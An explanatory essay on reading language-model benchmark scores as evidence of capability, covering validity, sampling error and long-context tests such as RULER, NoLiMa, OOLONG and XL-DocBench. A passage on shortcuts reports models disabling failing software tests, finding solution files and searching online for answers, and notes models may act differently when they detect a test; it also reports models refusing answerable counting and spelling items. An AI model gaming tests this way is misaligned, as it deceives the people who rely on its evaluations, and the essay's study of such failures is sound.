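# Interpreting benchmark results as evidence of what language models can do

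## What a benchmark score is and what must hold for it to show an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For language models, the tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or long documents to search. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Chief executives have quoted their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Regulators also use benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act lists them among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

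Most of these readers want to know whether a model can reason about mathematics or write working software, and few care about the items themselves. Their question is about capability, which is what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so in a given run. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a capability can't be measured directly, the way a person's height can. It has to be inferred from the score.

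### Building and running a benchmark

To build a benchmark, researchers choose an ability to measure and design a test of it that a computer can score. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, is an example that *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. To measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, annotators wrote word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Each problem has a reference answer, which the benchmark's authors count as correct. Scoring is by exact match, so a model gets credit for a problem only if its final number equals the reference answer.

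Exact match is by far the most common scoring rule, but it does not work for an essay or a legal memo, where no single string of words is right. A person, or a second language model with a rubric (a written list of what a good answer contains), has to grade these instead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. This guide for outside testers comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

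To run the benchmark, a tester puts each item in a prompt (the instructions that the model receives), chooses settings such as how long the model may reason, collects the output, extracts the answer, marks it and averages the marks. Some of these choices seem clerical but can change the score substantially. A model that solves each item on one try in ten scores 10% on average when it gets one try per item. If the tester instead allows ten tries and counts an item as solved when any of them succeeds, a rule called pass@10, the same model scores about 65%, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Both scores are accurate, but a reader needs to know the rule to interpret either one.

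### From the score to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The first claim is fairly safe because olympiad problems often call on related techniques. The second needs far more evidence because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems provide little evidence about either. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that validity belongs to a claim together with its evidence, so the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

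If a model scores 80% on 500 bookkeeping problems, many conditions must hold before a firm can conclude that the model can keep its books.

The answers must be marked correctly. Marking fails when the reference answers are wrong, as some were even in Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote. It also fails when the software rejects "1,200.00" because the reference answer is "1200". Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output formats at least some of the time. Some models have trouble producing the format itself, so they may fail a bookkeeping question for reasons unrelated to bookkeeping.

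The model must also have worked the answers out. Contamination is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to a benchmark's items or answers. A model that read the 500 problems with their solutions on a web page during training can repeat the solutions without doing any accounting. Later experiments have tried to measure how much contamination raises scores. A similar problem can arise without contamination. Bean and colleagues note that when a field keeps whichever methods raise the score on one test, the methods gradually come to fit that test.

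A test must also cover the ability it is supposed to measure. If all 500 problems concern invoices, the score doesn't measure skill at payroll. Bean and colleagues give the subtler example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large, awkward numbers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test is supposed to measure. A bookkeeping test has low construct validity for bookkeeping if most wrong answers come from misreading a convoluted story. The broader the ability, the harder it is to build a valid test. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* children's book that claims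 to show everything in the world, and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. They argue that any test set is finite and made for a particular context, so it can't stand for ability in general.

The 80% also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and other means that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. For example, the tester might let the model use a spreadsheet for the bookkeeping problems. The model in the original GSM8K paper had a calculator. Someone who runs GSM8K without one is testing a different set-up, so Bean and colleagues prefer to have such tools built into the benchmark.

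Last, the model must also show the ability in the firm's office, where receipts are missing and nobody has phrased the question neatly. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The International Network's guide adds that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and such cues are unlikely in ordinary use.

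Even when all of this holds, a score may be unreliable. Reliability is how far a result stays the same when somebody repeats the test or varies it slightly. If a model scores 80% one day and 74% after the tester reshuffles the answer options, the result is unreliable. A sound benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used to test new methods, is a clear example. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on it. Such a score may still be good evidence that a model can read digits, but it doesn't help in choosing between two models that both can.

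### Why a failure usually tells less than a success

If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, it can solve that problem under those conditions. A failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, refused to answer, put a correct answer in the wrong format or run out of its allotted compute.

Whether a model completes a task can depend on how much computing it is allowed. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, under a range of token budgets. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On one simulated network attack, which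 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded until the budget reached at least 30 million. A tester who had stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of these as failures.

The errors also tend to understate what models can do on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly with the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones people most want to know about. AISI estimated that the best current models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when it is 50 million.

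A larger compute budget doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A failure is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if raising the budget didn't improve the score. Some doubt remains even then, because the test procedure may have kept the extra compute from helping, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

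A model can get items right without having the ability being tested. Guessing alone gives 25% on questions with four options. The International Network's guide lists other shortcuts: models have searched for the benchmark's answers online, disabled software tests that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. The average score counts all of these as successes, so the guide tells testers to read transcripts of what the model did. Testers can also inflate a score by trying many prompts on the same items they report results for. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends tuning prompts on one part of the items, typically 70–80%, and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

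The asymmetry also depends on the claim. Somebody who worries that a model could break into a computer network needs to know whether it can ever succeed, so one real success outweighs many failures. The firm with the bookkeeping needs reliable work. If the model fails one time in five under the firm's own conditions, with its software and budget, those failures are direct evidence of how reliable the model is for that work.

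### Sampling error

Even a perfect test would leave some uncertainty, because 500 items are only a sample of the problems one could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. For items that a tester marks simply right or wrong, with $p$ the share correct and $n$ the number of items, the standard error, the typical size of this gap, is

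$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 3.5 points here: 76.5% to 83.5%. Intervals that testers build this way contain the pool's true score about 95% of the time. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 500 items. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the 3-point gap has a margin of about 4.8 points either way, so it could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, because models tend to get the same items wrong and the shared difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the margin shrinks to about 3.4 points, which is still too wide to show that the second model is better. Gaps like this are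 common in rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a statistics library, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

The simple formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller accounted for this grouping and calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for DROP, against 0.44 from the simple formula. If the 500 bookkeeping problems were ten questions about each of 50 companies, and the model got each company's questions either all right or all wrong, the test would in effect have 50 items and the margin would be about 11 points.

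The right interval also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's exact items from accuracy on similar items in general. The simple interval is valid for similar items in general but too wide for the exact items, because those are fixed and the only randomness left is in the model's answers. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence to tell which is better on similar questions.

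The interval does not account for failures in the steps from score to claim. Suppose 25 of the 500 reference answers are wrong. A model that makes no mistakes then scores about 95%, and the interval does not reflect the missing five points. Nor does it reflect the effects of leaked answers, a poor prompt or a test whose 500 problems are all about invoices. Adding more items of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting any of these problems.

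### How benchmarks measure up in practice

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers attend to these matters. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to cut these to 522, and 29 experts then picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. An expert filled in a long questionnaire for each of these, covering the ability, the items, the scoring and the conclusions.

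About a fifth of the articles never defined the ability they set out to measure. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% concerned a contested concept, such as harmlessness, with many possible definitions or no clear one. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever data is easily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others can't tell whether a 3-point lead is due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

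Some of these figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two experts independently read 46 of the articles and agreed on whether an article defined its concept only 53.7% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. They agreed on the sampling method, for which they could select several options, 37.8% of the time. Part of this disagreement may reflect how hard it is to say what counts as a definition, which supports the review's criticism, but "about a fifth" is still a rough figure. The 16.0% is probably more reliable, because it is easier to check whether an article reports an error bar. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some influential ones.

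Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, though they think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over the years. They are more doubtful about treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### Why flawed benchmarks have driven progress anyway

Machine learning has advanced quickly while relying on benchmarks, which is odd if they are this weak. Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). According to statistical theory, test items should be kept secret. Researchers instead put them on the internet and competed on them for years, which should have produced models that fitted the test and little else.

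Hardt's explanation in his essay is that model rankings carry over to other data where scores do not. The main evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, when a neural network beat all its rivals at classifying the images. Researchers later checked whether models kept the same order on other data, and they largely did. The researchers also assembled ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar collections.

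This explains a good deal about progress, because a field can improve by repeatedly picking the better of two methods, which needs only their ranking. But a firm deciding whether a model can keep its books must rely on the level of the score, which Hardt says does not replicate.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as trustworthy as those of the ImageNet years. Developers now train models on huge scrapes of the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher because it saw more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top, a problem also seen in voting systems. As models become better than the people who mark them, testers use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own output. Statisticians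 can correct some of that bias with a small number of human-checked answers, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of those answers would.

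## Finding, matching and counting in synthetic long texts

Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Some developers advertise windows of a million tokens or more. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly ten books of that length. A model may accept a text but still fail to use what is in it, so researchers have to test that separately.

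Many of their tests use synthetic texts. A computer program assembles each text and puts the answer in it, so the right answer is known. The program can also produce items that no model has seen in training, and it can lengthen a task while changing little else. This avoids several problems of the bookkeeping test, such as wrong reference answers and leaked items. The weak point of synthetic texts is construct validity, because they may allow shortcuts that real texts don't, and success on them may not carry over to real documents. Researchers have spent several years removing those shortcuts.

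### Needles in haystacks

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023, a tester inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long filler text, often essays by the investor Paul Graham, and asks the model a question about the needle. In one common version, the needle gives a "special magic number", such as 12345, and the model has to report it. The tester repeats this at many text lengths and needle positions and colours a grid green wherever the model succeeds. The blogger nrehiew recalls in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that all-green grids often went viral.

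A green grid on a needle-in-a-haystack test shows that the model can retrieve text from every part of its context window, but not much more. The needle, such as a magic number in an essay about start-ups, stands out from the surrounding text, and the question repeats the needle's wording. The model only has to find the repeated phrase and copy what follows it.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the needle-in-a-haystack test and adds harder tasks, for a total of 13. Some retrieval tasks have several needles, and in the hardest one the haystack consists entirely of other needles. A tracking task scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and the model must name every variable that equals 12345. In an aggregation task, the model must return the ten most common words in a long list. Two question-answering tasks hide a relevant passage among unrelated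 ones.

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Every model had a claimed context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored above 85.6% at that length. This threshold was the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, at 4,000 tokens. They call the longest input at which a model exceeds the threshold its effective length. The threshold depends on the choice of reference model, not on anything in the tasks, so a different reference model would have given different effective lengths.

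RULER no longer separates the best models well. In Sandlund's tests from October 2026, GPT-5.4 scored between 93% and 95% at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens.

### Removing the shared words

Most of RULER's retrieval questions share words with the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that overlap. In one example, the needle is a sentence saying that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the sentence, because it can't find it by matching words from the question.

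GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. It plainly had the knowledge and could make the link, so the longer text must have caused the drop. Modarressi and colleagues count a length as effective if a model keeps at least 85% of its own short-text score. For GPT-4o that threshold is about 84%, which it met only up to 8,000 tokens. These figures are now out of date, but they showed that strong scores on needle tests had depended partly on matching words.

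The gap between the two kinds of task is still easy to see in small open models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on both. As the text grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy falls from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Its NoLiMa score is already low at 4,000 tokens, and some of the errors may come from missing knowledge rather than the length of the text. A small model may not know where the Semper Opera House is, and then it would fail however short the text was.

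### Telling similar passages apart

Surrounding a passage with similar ones also makes it harder to find. Multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, uses a long conversation in which a user keeps requesting poems, essays and other pieces, sometimes several on the same topic. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the second poem about tapirs. Google introduced the task and OpenAI later extended it. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so the right one doesn't stand out by its style, and the model may have to tell apart as many as eight similar replies by their order. The score measures how much of the reply the model reproduces, so a small copying error lowers it only slightly.

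The models that did best on one such task were not the best on others. VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Michelangelo benchmark reveals limitations of long context LLMs* describes an early comparison of ten models on three long-text tasks. Gemini models did best on MRCR, GPT models on another task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the third.

nrehiew's complaint about MRCR is that the model still only locates a passage and copies it. Several models scored above 95% at 8,000 tokens, so the underlying job is easy, and it's a long way from finding the mistake in a financial report. GPT-5.2 illustrates the problem. It did very well on MRCR, yet it scored only half as much as its predecessor GPT-5 when the task was to count things across a text of 128,000 tokens.

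### Counting across the whole text: OOLONG

That counting test comes from *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). In the tests above, the answer usually depends on a small part of the text and the rest is noise. Oolong's synthetic part has questions whose answers depend on all or nearly all of the text.

To make an item, a program starts from a dataset of short texts that people have already labelled, such as phone messages marked as spam or not spam. It picks a random mix of the labels, so a model can't rely on how common spam usually is. It then draws messages to fit the mix, gives each one a date and a user number, and continues until the text is about 95% of the target length. The model sees the messages without their labels. Here is a miniature version:

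| User | Message |
|---|---|
| 14 | WIN a free holiday! Text YES now |
| 22 | Running late, start without me |
| 14 | Parcel held. Pay £2 at this link |
| 14 | Did you feed the cat? |
| 31 | Cheap loans, no checks, reply today |
| 22 | Happy birthday!! |

If the question is how many messages are spam, the answer is 3. Changing any one message from spam to ordinary, or the reverse, changes the answer, so the model can't skip anything. A harder question might concern only user 14, who sent two spam messages, and other questions compare the periods before and after a date. For questions with a number as the answer, OOLONG gives partial credit:

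$$\text{score} = 0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|}$$

where $y$ is the right number and $\hat{y}$ is the model's. In the miniature, an answer of 3 earns 1, an answer of 4 earns 0.75 and an answer of 5 earns about 0.56.

Labelling any single message is meant to be easy. Bertsch and colleagues removed the texts that two fairly weak models both labelled wrongly, at most 0.64% of any dataset. They had to be strict because one wrong label can spoil every question that counts that message.

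Under this scoring rule, the same error rate produces a much lower score in a longer text. Messages in the spam dataset average 57 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,100 of them. Suppose that half are spam and that a model labels 99% correctly, with random mistakes in both directions. It makes about 21 mistakes, and although many cancel out, its total is still typically off by several messages. Its average score on the counting question would be about 0.45. At 8,000 tokens, with about 130 messages, the same model would score about 0.8. A falling score on these questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the model labels each message less accurately in a longer text.

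To check whether labelling mistakes caused the decline, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct labels into the text. This raised the four tested models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer texts. The difficulty must therefore be mostly in picking out the relevant messages and counting them. Skipped messages and double counting accumulate over a long text, just as labelling mistakes do.

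The table gives scores on the synthetic part, in per cent.

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results still help explain what a low score means, because many of the lost points didn't come from wrong counts. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer and described the task as impossible. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Overall, GPT-5.2 answered about 17% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 about 37%. GPT-5.2 may have been better at counting, or it may have attempted the easier questions.

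DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gave no answer in 56.3% of a sample of its responses on the synthetic part. It seems to have labelled the messages one by one until it hit its output limit. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of questions at 256,000 tokens but for only 11.8% at 512,000, and Bertsch and colleagues couldn't explain why. The oddest result came from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It scored zero at every length, while the version without extended reasoning scored 55.8% at 8,000 tokens. That zero doesn't show that the reasoning version can't count spam in a short list.

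More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5 nano did better on short texts at its high reasoning setting, but beyond 64,000 tokens the setting made almost no difference. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the high setting helps when the model has enough space left to write out a label for every message.

One objection to OOLONG's synthetic part is that a simple program could solve it by sending each message to a model and tallying the replies. Bertsch and colleagues accept this but point out that most people just upload a long document and type their question. Sandlund has since tried something close to that program, training a small Qwen model to split a text into pieces and hand them to copies of itself, none of which had room for more than 8,000 tokens. On texts of 320,000 tokens, this system scored 47.0%, against 47.9% for GPT-5.4 with the whole text in its window. Each score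 is based on only 30 questions, so its margin of error is up to 18 points either way, and the two systems could differ a good deal. Still, a model's OOLONG score when it reads everything in one go is weak evidence of what it could do with suitable software around it.

The work is harder to split up in OOLONG's other part, which uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show. Fans counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their counts serve as the reference answers. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool in place of the full transcript, its score on single episodes fell by about 16 points.

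### Alphabetical runs in random words: PredicateLongBench

OOLONG gets harder mainly by getting longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) kept its synthetic lists at about 128,000 tokens and varied other things.

The basic item is a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings. Five neighbouring strings somewhere in the list are in alphabetical order, and the model has to return them. With ordinary words and a run of three, an item might be "pear, apple, cherry, mango, banana", where the answer is "apple, cherry, mango". The program that generates the list puts a string that is late in the alphabet just before the run and an early one just after it, like "pear" and "banana" here, so that the run can't extend. A shuffled list of this size would also contain around 180 runs of five or more by chance, so the program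 breaks these up by swapping strings, which leaves exactly one right answer. Since nothing marks the place, a model has to keep comparing neighbours until it reaches the run.

Jain and Velingker generated 100 items for each variant. The table shows the percentage of items that each of three models from early 2026 got right at its high reasoning setting, with at most 16,000 tokens of output.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
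|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that each fit a spelling rule | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Five in order, with forbidden runs across list boundaries | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Five in order, with eight almost-sorted decoys scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five in order, with the same decoys near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

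In the spelling task, the first word might have to begin with "qa" and the second to end with "zt". The model can check each word on its own, and most models did better at this than at comparing pairs. Opus 4.6 did not, but all its failures on the spelling task were refusals.

The longest-run task builds its lists the same way as the basic task and changes only the question. A model asked for five words can stop once it has found them, but a model asked for the longest run has to continue to the end of the list and keep track of the longest run so far.

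The amount of searching a text requires also affects scores, even when the number of tokens stays the same. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that about 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The output limit was 128,000 tokens in both cases.

Decoys lowered accuracy the most. In the boundary variant, the program divides the words into 20 lists and places a sorted run of five words across each of the 19 boundaries. The instructions allow only runs within one list, so these 19 runs are all decoys. No model got more than 10% right.

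The result for the almost-sorted decoys is harder to believe. Each decoy is a sorted run of five words with two swapped. Jain and Velingker report that adding eight of them to the list lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1%. But a random five-word stretch has a 1 in 12 chance of being one swap away from sorted, so the basic list already contains about 2,000 such stretches. Around 50 of these, like the decoys, also follow a word late in the sort order and precede an early one. It's hard to see why eight more would matter so much, and something else about these lists may have made them harder. The same kind of decoy lowered scores much less in word lists from real documents, where Opus 4.6 went from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

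### How much the output limit explains

The limit of 16,000 output tokens includes the model's reasoning and is an eighth of the length of the list, so a model that writes out the words as it checks them can get through only a small part of the list. Jain and Velingker say that hitting the limit was the main cause of failure.

The effect of the limit can be measured directly for GPT-5.4, which was allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens, although answers longer than 16,000 were then counted as wrong. With the full allowance, it scores 92% on the basic task instead of 62%, so the limit accounts for 30 of its 38 failures. This also reduces its gap to Opus 4.6, which scored 97% within the smaller limit, from 35 points to five, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 items.

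The token limit explains less about results on the harder variants. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 improved a great deal on the longest-run variant, but still scored well below its result on the basic task. It barely improved on the variants with scattered decoys or forbidden runs. Jain and Velingker also reran Opus 4.6 with 64,000 tokens on five items where it had previously run out. It ran out again on some and refused to answer the others after using 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

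The 62% mostly reflects the token limit, but scores with decoys stayed near zero with eight times as many tokens. Even 128,000 tokens is only about enough to copy the list out once, so we don't know how a model would do with several times more. We also don't know how it would do if it were allowed to write a program, which could solve every item in a few lines.

### One model, several effective lengths

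Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated level of accuracy. It depends on the task, although people often quote it as a single property of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an effective length of more than 128,000 tokens in the results published with *RULER*, but only 2,000 on NoLiMa. The tests' different accuracy thresholds don't explain this gap, because NoLiMa's is slightly easier to meet. It is 85% of the model's own short-text score, so it can never be higher than 85%, while RULER's is 85.6%.

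The choice of bar can matter just as much. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 tasks from RULER and from the synthetic part of OOLONG at the same six lengths:

| Test | 10K tokens | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |

With RULER's threshold of 85.6%, GPT-5.4's effective length is at least 320,000 tokens on RULER and less than 10,000 on OOLONG. Its effective length on OOLONG rises to 20,000 tokens if the threshold is 61.0%, which is 85% of its score at 10,000 tokens, and to 160,000 if the threshold is 50%. Each OOLONG score again comes from 30 questions, so the model's narrow miss of the 61.0% threshold at 40,000 tokens could be luck.

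A buyer who reads that a model is "effective to 128,000 tokens" needs to know which task it was tested on and what score counted as effective. A score that is good enough for finding one clause in a contract may be far too low for adding up invoices.

### Separating length from weakness on short texts

A low score on a long text can mean that the length hurt the model, or that the model was poor at the task to begin with. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, separate the two by comparing each model with itself. They average its scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get its base ability, $B$. If $S_l$ is the score at a longer length $l$, the relative change is

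$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - B}{B}$$

A value of −0.2 means that the model has lost a fifth of its short-text score.

Yang and colleagues also apply the formula to published RULER results, with the score at 4,000 tokens as the base. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5 there and 66.6 at 128,000 tokens, and Yi 34B scored 93.3 and 77.3:

$$\frac{66.6 - 96.5}{96.5} \approx -0.31 \qquad \frac{77.3 - 93.3}{93.3} \approx -0.17$$

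Llama lost 31% of its short-text score and Yi only 17%. Llama still had the higher average across the longer lengths, 88.2 against 86.3, because it scored higher at the shorter of those lengths. Someone choosing a model for very long texts by average alone would have picked Llama, although Yi did better on them.

The formula also helps interpret the Qwen2.5-7B results. From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model lost 11% of its score in question answering and 53% in NoLiMa. Its low starting score on NoLiMa can't explain that difference, so greater length hurt its performance more when the question and the needle shared no words.

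For questions about documents, Yang and colleagues also first test the model on each question without the text and drop those it answers well. A model may have learned in training that the Qin dynasty collapsed before some ancient war, and could then answer a question about this without the document. Keeping such questions would hide a drop in performance as the texts get longer.

A relative score can mislead when a model does badly on short texts, because small changes then produce large percentages. A rise from 4% to 6% counts as a 50% gain, though it may be noise, and Yang and colleagues warn against using the formula in such cases. The score can also make a mediocre model look good, since one that scores 40% at every length has lost nothing. The formula is most useful to developers comparing two methods of extending a context window that they have tried on different models. Someone who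 needs a model to read texts of 128,000 tokens should compare the plain scores at that length, on a task as close as possible to the real one.

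## Answering questions about real long documents: XL-DocBench

Someone who consults a 300-page annual report often doesn't know where the answer to their question is, or whether the report contains it. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, tests models in this situation. It has 1,519 questions about 331 real documents, such as annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and technical manuals. The median document has 211 pages, and the largest set of related documents has 2,303 pages in total.

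### Making and marking the questions

Language models drafted the questions in XL-DocBench, and people checked them. A program first divides each document into a tree of chapters, sections and pages. A model reads summaries of several branches and proposes a question that should require all of them to answer. A second model then checks whether the question can still be answered with any one branch missing, and the program discards it if so. Another filter gives a model the question without the document and discards the question if the model can answer it from general knowledge or the wording.

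The researchers then had 194 experts answer the questions again from the full documents and mark the pages and quotes that support each answer. Of 3,550 draft questions, 2,104 passed this check, and the researchers removed another 585 as too easy. The experts marked 2.3 pages per question on average, and 72.6% of the questions need more than one page. The pages are usually close together, but in about 5% of cases they are more than 255 pages apart.

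Each question belongs to one of twelve types. For example, a ranking question might be which division had the third-highest costs, and a set-difference question might be which products appear in one year's report but not in the next. About 14% of the questions are unanswerable because the document lacks something they depend on, and the right response is to point this out.

A script marks the answers. It accepts a text answer that contains or closely resembles the reference answer, and on an unanswerable question it looks for a phrase such as "not in the document". The rule for numbers is unclear because the written description requires whole numbers to match exactly, but the published outline of the code accepts anything within 5%. If the script treats years as ordinary numbers, it would accept 1950 when the correct answer is 2020.

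### Page images, extracted text and retrieval

The researchers gave models the documents in three ways. In the first, the model receives every page as an image. In the second, it receives text that software has extracted from the pages, which can fill up to 80% of its context window. For GPT-5.4 that is about 800,000 tokens, more than three times the length of the average document. In the third, retrieval, an agent searches the document and reads only the pages it finds. They tested three such agents: MDocAgent, SimpleDoc and DeepRead.

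The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-5.4 got right with each method. The figures for answerable questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | All questions | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 26.9 | 24 | 44.9 |
| Extracted text | 37.3 | 32 | 70.6 |
| MDocAgent | 35.0 | 37 | 22.0 |
| SimpleDoc | 44.0 | 41 | 60.7 |
| DeepRead | 32.2 | 33 | 27.6 |

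All five models that the researchers tested with both text and images scored higher with text, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. GPT-5.4 did better with text even on questions about charts (34.8% against 28.4%), although text extraction loses the shape of a chart.

SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, but the other two agents did worse overall than GPT-5.4 reading the full text. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) also found that the value of retrieval varies when they tested models on *LongBench v2*, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved excerpts than with its 128,000-token window filled. GPT-4o did slightly better with the window filled.

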